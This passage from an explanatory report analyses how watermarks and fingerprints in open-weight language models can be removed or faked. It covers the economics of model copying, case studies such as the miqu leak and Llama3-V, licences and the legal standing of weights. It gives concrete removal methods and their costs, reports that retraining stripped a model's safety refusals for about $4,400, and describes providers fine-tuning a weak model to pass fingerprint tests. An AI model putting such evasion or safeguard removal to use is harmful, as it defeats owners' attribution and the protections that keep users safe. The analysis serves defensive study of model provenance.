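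Gloaguen and colleagues point out a much easier attack. No prominent open language model has a bias in its last layer, so the owner has to add one to hold the mark. An attacker can remove that bias, which erases the mark completely, takes almost no computing, and restores the model's original quality. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker knows that the original biases were all zero, and the theorem assumes an attacker without that knowledge.

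Fine-tuning also works without this knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a watermarked Llama-2-7B for 500 steps on web text, and the share of texts that the owner could detect fell from 98 to 24 per cent. The model's perplexity improved slightly, from 7.5 to 7.1. Ordinary text reflects how often people use each word, so training on it shifts the biases in the direction that removes the watermark.

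The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether removal costs as much as training. It limits how close an attacker with a given amount of knowledge can get to the original biases, but it doesn't account for the cost of acquiring more knowledge. If an attacker can learn enough from some ordinary text and a few dollars of computing, removal can be cheap even though the theorem is true.

Distance is also an imperfect measure of quality. Adding the same large number to every bias moves the biases a long way but doesn't change the model's output, which depends only on the differences between scores.

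### OpenStamp

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) presents another watermark for identifying generated text rather than proving ownership of a model, and it is harder to disable. It changes the weights of the output layer, which every language model needs to turn its internal numbers into scores for tokens. It uses about 250 lists of favoured tokens instead of the fixed preferences of Christ and colleagues. The lists that apply at each point depend on the meaning of the preceding text, so an attacker can't find the watermark just by counting common words.

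To test a passage, the owner compares its probability under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked original. The original output layer has to stay private, because anyone who had it could subtract it from the marked one and find the mark. This makes OpenStamp unsuitable for models that are already public. The comparison also has no fixed rate of false matches, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it.

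Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on web text for up to 2,500 steps, or about 60 million tokens. OpenStamp and three other watermarks for open models, including the one by Christ and colleagues, all became harder to detect, but OpenStamp remained the easiest to detect. At the prices used earlier, the full 2,500 steps would cost less than $4.

They also trained the models to follow instructions, as many users of open models do. The table shows the share of texts that the owner could detect afterwards, with the threshold set to flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts.

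| Model and mark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp | 100% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B, mark of Christ and colleagues | 97% | 71% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenStamp | 99.8% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B, mark of Christ and colleagues | 94% | 59% |

OpenStamp did better on general text, but not on the kind of text covered by the new training. The users in this scenario aren't trying to remove the watermark, so any weakening of it costs them nothing extra.

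The most drastic test replaced the whole output layer with random numbers and retrained only that layer. This certainly removes the mark, but the model was still useless after retraining on 800 million tokens. The marked model had a perplexity of 15.1, compared with 78,529 after 80 million tokens of retraining and 352 after 800 million.

Bakshi and colleagues conclude that the attack takes a lot of compute. In their test, 800 million tokens of training were not enough, but that is a small amount. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would take about 8 H100-hours and cost $16, because most of the network processes the text without needing to change. Perplexity was also still falling quickly when the test ended. A good output layer for the rest of the network exists, since the original was one, but the test didn't measure how much more training an attacker would need to find another.

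Starting from random numbers is also a poor choice for an attacker, because the marked layer already works well and differs from the original only by a small offset. The attacker could instead add moderate noise to that layer and then train it, or fine-tune the whole model for more than 2,500 steps.

### Why lower bounds are hard

One successful attack is enough to show that removal is cheap. If it costs 1 per cent as much as training, the removal cost ratio is at most 1 per cent, and a better attack may lower it further. But researchers can show that removal is expensive only by ruling out every cheaper attack, including those nobody has thought of. A failed attack shows only that the attack didn't work with the settings and amount of computing they tried.

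Cryptographers often show that breaking a system would also solve another problem believed to be hard. Persistency follows this pattern, but Adi and colleagues assumed it and did not prove it for a real network. Proving it is difficult because the marked model already contains most of what training would have to produce. A fine-tuning run from the marked model can therefore be short, while the same run from random weights would achieve almost nothing.

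*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Turan and colleagues, 2024) limits the attacker's computing time directly. In its version of a watermark, the owner sends a suspect questions that look like ordinary inputs but that the marked model gets wrong. Someone with enough time to train their own model can answer them correctly, but someone with a stolen copy and much less time can't. Głuch and colleagues prove that for every learning task at least one of three things exists:

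- a watermark of this kind
- an adversarial defence, which protects a model against inputs designed to mislead it
- a transferable attack, which efficiently produces ordinary-looking inputs that mislead every efficient defender

They also prove that some fairly simple tasks have watermarks that resist attackers with less time than training takes. This result is closer to what an owner wants than a limit on lost quality. But the general theorem doesn't guarantee a watermark for any particular task, because the task may have one of the other two instead. It also doesn't establish how much computation removal would take for a particular neural network.

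For large models, owners have to rely on experiments, which would be more informative if researchers let the attacker use an amount of computing closer to what training requires. Retraining OpenStamp's output layer took about 0.01 per cent of the computing needed to pretrain a model of that size. An attacker could use a hundred times as much and still need only about 1 per cent of the computing required to pretrain a new model.

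## How the costs affect theft, licensing and open release

Whether copying a model is worthwhile depends on the cost of removing its watermark, the price of obtaining a model lawfully and the risk of a penalty.

### The copier's choice

Someone who cares only about money gains by copying a marked model if:

**Removal cost + value of lost quality + (chance of being caught × penalty) < cost of the cheapest lawful alternative**

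The lawful alternatives to copying a model are to buy a licence, use a free model or train a new one. "Being caught" means the owner finds the copy, proves where it came from and makes the copier pay. The penalty includes damages, legal fees and the cost of withdrawing a product.

As an invented example, suppose that removing a mark costs $200 and does no damage, a licence costs $20,000 and the penalty is $500,000. Training an equally good model would cost $118,000, the earlier estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters. The licence is the cheapest lawful option, so copying pays if the chance of being caught, *p*, satisfies:

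200 + 500,000 × p < 20,000

p < 19,800 ÷ 500,000 ≈ 4%

The table changes one part of the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Copying pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Removal costs $2,000 | 3.6% |
| Removal costs $10,000 | 2.0% |
| The licence costs $5,000 | 1.0% |
| The penalty is $50,000 | 39.6% |
| Training costs $1 million | 4.0% |
| The owner sells no licences | 23.6% |

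Someone who could train the model for $118,000 would not accept a higher total cost for an illegal copy. Below that limit, the licence price and the penalty determine whether copying saves money, and a more expensive training run makes no difference while a licence is on sale. If the owner refuses to sell licences, copiers have a reason to accept almost six times as much risk.

A penalty deters people only if they can pay it. A start-up with $50,000 in assets can't lose $500,000, so it might gain by copying even with a one-in-three chance of being caught. A large company may lose more than the damages, because its customers would hear about the case.

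### How cheap removal helps a copier

In the example, raising the cost of removal from $200 to $2,000 barely changes the result. Cheap removal matters mainly because it lowers the chance of being caught.

Suppose the owner has a 50 per cent chance of becoming suspicious of a service, the test then has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the mark, and the owner then has a 50 per cent chance of winning a $500,000 penalty. The overall chance of a penalty is 20 per cent, so the copier's expected loss is $100,000, five times the price of a licence. If removing the watermark cuts the test's chance of success to 8 per cent, the overall chance falls to 2 per cent and the expected loss to $10,000, which is half the price of a licence, so copying becomes cheaper than licensing.

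This copier would spend at most $10,000 on removal, or about 8.5 per cent of the training cost, because the expected penalty uses up the other half of the licence price. A watermark can therefore deter some copiers even if removing it costs far less than training a new model. If removal cost 17 per cent as much as training, it would cost as much as the licence, and copying wouldn't save money even for someone with no risk of being caught. The estimated computing cost of erasing a fingerprint from a language model is well below both percentages.

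Removing the watermark affects only the evidence that the watermark provides. The owner may also learn about the copy from a former employee, find copied code or notice that two models make the same mistakes. If such evidence gives the owner a 4 per cent chance of winning a penalty, copying isn't profitable in the example, however cheap removal becomes.

### Free models

A free model can remove the financial reason to copy a marked one. Suppose the free model is as good as the marked model but would cost $2,000 to adapt to the copier's software, while the marked model would need no adaptation. Copying then pays only if the chance of being caught is below 0.36 per cent. If both models need the same adaptation, copying never pays.

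The marked model is more tempting if it is better than the free one. If it would earn the copier $15,000 more, copying it is more profitable than using the free model when the chance of being caught is below 3 per cent. In their evasion tests, Nasery and colleagues assumed that the thief had no equally good model. That is reasonable for someone who has stolen one of the best closed models, but it would be wrong for many ordinary business uses.

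Evidence about those uses comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, who investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

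The investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as case studies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, defining significant use as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) quoted Airbnb's explanation that Qwen was "fast and cheap" in an April letter to the company.

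These companies had no need to steal a model of similar quality, though the investigation can't show what they would have done without a free one. The chairmen were arguing for restrictions and chose the three companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. More broadly, the chairmen reported that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading site for open models over the preceding year.

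The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would deprive the affected companies of some free alternatives and make unauthorised copies of other models more attractive. The chairmen also propose an American programme of open-weight models, which could replace the lost alternatives if its models were good enough.

Depending on a free model can still be expensive. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

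### Selling access, selling copies or releasing the weights

An owner can reduce the risk of copying by limiting who gets the weights. If customers can only send questions to the model, anyone who wants to remove a watermark from the weights must steal them first. Customers can still train another model on the answers, which is called distillation, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of doing this. When the weights are private, a backdoor watermark protects mainly against a hacker or a dishonest employee, and a text watermark offers more protection against distillation.

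An owner who sells copies lets every customer examine the weights and try to remove the watermark. Each customer's employees can also leak the model. A separate fingerprint for each customer helps trace a leak, but two customers could compare their copies to see which weights differ, or average the weights to weaken both fingerprints.

An owner who publishes the weights no longer needs to prevent copying, but may still want credit or payment from large users. Anyone can then try to remove the mark, with no limit on time or attempts. The House investigation gives an idea of what it costs to change the behaviour of a large open model. Retraining Zhipu's newest model cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Refusals are easier to remove than a secret mark in one respect, though, because whoever retrains the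 model can check the result by sending it harmful requests.

A removable mark still works against people who don't try to remove it, such as an employee who uploads a company's copy without knowing it is marked. Suppose 80 of 100 unauthorised users leave the mark alone and 20 try to remove it. If the owner detects 90 per cent of the first group's copies and 5 per cent of the second group's, the owner detects 73 of the 100 copies.

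The copies that the owner misses may be the most valuable, because a company that builds a large business on a stolen model has more reason to hide the theft. There seem to be no public figures on how many unauthorised users try to remove a watermark, so owners can't yet estimate from experience what share of stolen copies they will miss.

### The leak of miqu-1-70b

The Mistral model that a business partner's employee leaked in January 2024 was called miqu-1-70b. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people began to suspect where it came from because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". Its high test scores drew more attention. The Decoder reported that it outperformed Mistral Medium, the company's strongest model at the time, in some tests.

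When Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak, he described the model as a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2. In the part of his statement that VentureBeat quotes, Mensch didn't explain what kind of watermark it was or whether Mistral used it to identify the leaker.

Mensch left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that the uploader take the model down. In the discussion below, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether compressing the model had removed the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given its partners a compressed version. If so, the compression wasn't meant to remove the watermark, and Mistral could have checked beforehand that the watermark survived it.

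Other people expanded the compressed weights back to a more precise format and combined them with other models. One such combination, *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 GGUF*, came with a warning that users were taking on a legal risk and should limit it to personal use. Its creator added that Mistral "has been cool about it so far".

These users had little reason to pay for removal, because Mistral had already recognised the model and wasn't pursuing them. If they expected almost no penalty, even an unremovable watermark would not have deterred them. The employee who leaked the model may have faced a much larger penalty, but the public accounts don't establish what happened.

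### The copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

The Llama3-V case shows how an owner can recognise its model without having planted a watermark in it. On 29 May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford students announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University.

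The first public evidence came from the code. In the Hugging Face post *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163 pointed out that the two models had the same structure and configuration file, apart from renamed variables. They also used the same special tokens, which the MiniCPM team had defined.

The MiniCPM team then ran Llama3-V's weights with its own code, and they worked once it renamed the parameters. It also tested both models on 1,000 images of ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo. Team members had labelled such images for training but had not published them, so other developers were unlikely to have used them.

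Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave the same answer for 87 per cent of the images, while no other pair of models in the comparison agreed on any. Llama3-V made 236 mistakes and MiniCPM made 194, including 182 on the same images. If the mistakes were independent, the expected overlap would be about 46. Hard images would increase the overlap for any two models, but they can't explain why Llama3-V had learned to read the characters at all.

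The private images worked like a trigger set that the team had created by accident, without any extra work. A copier couldn't easily remove it without knowing which unusual skills to look for. The team also noticed that Llama3-V behaved much like MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights, though it presented this as a question rather than a conclusion. If someone did add noise, it took almost no computing and failed to disguise the model.

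On 4 June, the two students apologised for not doing full due diligence, according to Caixin's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). The South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reported that they had also admitted their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's. One of them said the team had taken down all references to Llama3-V, China Daily reported. The model had already received several thousand downloads, so other people could check the MiniCPM team's results.

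The inequality doesn't capture the whole motive in this case. MiniCPM was free, so using it with proper credit would have cost almost nothing. But a team that gives credit can't claim to have built the whole model. One participant in the Hugging Face discussion complained that the developers had advertised performance above that of OpenAI's GPT-4o for $500. For people who want recognition or investment, giving up such a claim is a drawback of the lawful option.

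Neither case can show how often copying succeeds, because a copy would not appear in the news if its holder removed every trace of its origin or used it only in private. Owners therefore probably recognise copies of their models less often than the known cases suggest, and there are too few cases to estimate how often copiers are penalised.

### Attribution in current licences

Developers who release their weights can use the licence to require credit. Moonshot did this for Kimi K2 in July 2025. A company using the model in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

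The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, whose weights the company released in July 2026, keeps this rule with the new name. A second rule applies to any business that gives customers direct access to language models. If the business and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using the model commercially. Both rules exempt purely internal use and use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

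The threshold for hosting companies is so low that almost all cloud platforms reselling models exceed it, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. When Willison (2026) wrote *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, seven providers were already offering K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Few customers can easily run the model themselves, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files total 1.56 terabytes.

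A licence that charges only large users depends less on a watermark than one that charges everyone. Small users get the model free, so they gain nothing by hiding their use of it. Large hosting companies have more assets to lose, and they usually advertise a model by name because that attracts customers. The harder case is a company that builds the model into a product and presents the model as its own.

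Cursor did this with Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer routed the product's internet traffic through his own software and found the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. The House investigation also credits an independent developer with the discovery, although The Decoder had credited tests by Kimi employees.

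Cursor had a commercial licence, but VentureBeat suggests it may not have met the attribution terms at first. Cursor had an incentive to omit Kimi's name, because investors valued it partly as a company that does its own AI research. About a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest went into Cursor's further training. A watermark might not have survived that much training, but the exposed name identified the base model without one.

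### The legal standing of weights and distilled copies

A watermark can help show that one model came from another, but it doesn't make the copying illegal. In the United States, weights and outputs usually don't count as original works under copyright law, according to a presentation by Guan on the website of DePaul University's law school. Courts also haven't decided whether large-scale distillation is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

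The main difficulty with claiming copyright in outputs is that US copyright requires a human author. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that if an AI model's answers have no copyright, training another model on them isn't copyright infringement, at least under traditional doctrine. Distillation also copies how a model behaves, and copyright doesn't protect methods of operation.

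Owners may do better with contract or trade secret law. A contract can forbid a customer to share the weights or train a competing model on the model's answers, but someone who downloads a leaked copy may never have agreed to it. Trade secret law may protect weights that a company keeps confidential, but it is of little use once the company has published them.

How a copier gets access can also matter. An article in War on the Rocks notes that breaking a user agreement is usually a civil matter, and distinguishes it from a fraudulent scheme to gain access with invented identities.

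US policy is also unsettled. On 1 September 2026, the Department of Justice argued in a case against OpenAI that training on copyrighted text is fair use. About a week later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI condemned the distillation of American models. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the government can't consistently hold both positions. Fraudulent access would be one reason to treat distillation differently, but it wouldn't apply to a student model trained on answers that its developer obtained openly.

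Some proposals would penalise foreign companies without relying on copyright. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes using the Entity List, through which the US government restricts exports to named companies. It also suggests considering sanctions under a 2022 law on stolen intellectual property. These measures could greatly increase the penalty for companies that depend on American chips, but have less effect on others.

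In the invented example, legal uncertainty lowers the owner's chance of winning a penalty. With the mark intact, copying becomes profitable only if that chance falls from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. Once the copier removes the mark, copying is profitable even at 50 per cent.

### Faked matches

A match is weaker evidence if someone can produce it without copying the model. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can choose trigger pictures that many independent image classifiers will label the same way. A related problem arises with language models when the company running one makes it imitate another.

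*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) studies providers that charge for a strong model but secretly run a cheaper, weaker one. The provider knows how customers test which model they are getting and what kinds of question they ask, but not the exact questions. It builds its own version of the test, finds answers from the weak model that pass as the strong model's, and fine-tunes the weak model to give more answers like them.

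The weak model can't imitate the strong one on everything, but Zhang and colleagues prove that a small adapter can be enough to make the two models' answers similar if the test questions are sufficiently alike. In their experiments, the adapted models consistently passed representative fingerprint tests and stayed useful for ordinary questions.

A provider using this method wants its model to be mistaken for the strong model, whereas a thief wants a stolen model to go unrecognized. The method still matters in ownership disputes because it shows that two models can match on a test without sharing weights. A hosting company could also use it to pass off a cheaper model as one it had licensed.

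Secret question-and-answer pairs are harder to imitate because the forger has to know them. But once an owner reveals the pairs in a dispute, anyone can cheaply train another model to give the same answers. A later match on those pairs would prove almost nothing, so the owner would need other pairs that are still secret or a comparison of the weights.

False accusations also weaken deterrence by making lawful choices riskier. Suppose a company can adapt a free model for $2,000 but has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly losing $500,000 in an ownership dispute. The expected cost of the lawful choice rises to $7,000, and copying remains less expensive until the chance of being caught reaches 1.36 per cent, up from 0.36 per cent. A test that leads to more false accusations can therefore make copying more attractive, even if it also helps catch a few more thieves.

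### Fingerprints backed by deposits

The white paper *OML* proposes that users pay a deposit before they receive a fingerprinted model. It calls such models "open, monetizable and loyal" because users can run the weights themselves, but the owner still earns money and keeps some control over their use. In the first version, OML 1.0, the owner plants secret questions and answers in each model. If a check shows that a user has broken the terms, the user can lose the deposit.

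A deposit avoids two of the difficulties with an ordinary penalty. The owner doesn't have to win a court case to collect the money, and users can't escape by having no assets. But someone still has to detect the violation. If a user would save $20,000 in fees by cheating, the deposit must be large enough that the expected loss exceeds this saving:

**Deposit > fees avoided ÷ chance of detection**

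The table ignores the small cost of removing the fingerprint and assumes that tying up money costs a user 5 per cent a year.

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed | Yearly cost to an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 2% | $1 million | $50,000 |

If cheap removal or evasion reduces the chance of detection to 2 per cent, funding the deposit would cost an honest user more than twice as much as using the model. Most honest users would probably choose another model. A smaller deposit would attract more customers but wouldn't deter those who know how to defeat the fingerprint.

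This is a serious problem for OML 1.0, because Nasery and colleagues made nearly all the secret questions fail in nine of the ten schemes they tested. Four of the five researchers on that study also worked on OML. Their later paper, *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (2024), surveys several ways to build such a system, so the weakness of one kind of fingerprint doesn't rule out the idea.

Deposits also can't deter people who get the model from someone else, because those people haven't paid one. If a customer's employee leaks a copy, the owner might use a surviving fingerprint to identify which customer should lose the deposit, but not to penalize the people who download the leak. The customer's deposit would therefore have to cover the damage from a public leak, which could be far more than the fees a single customer might avoid.
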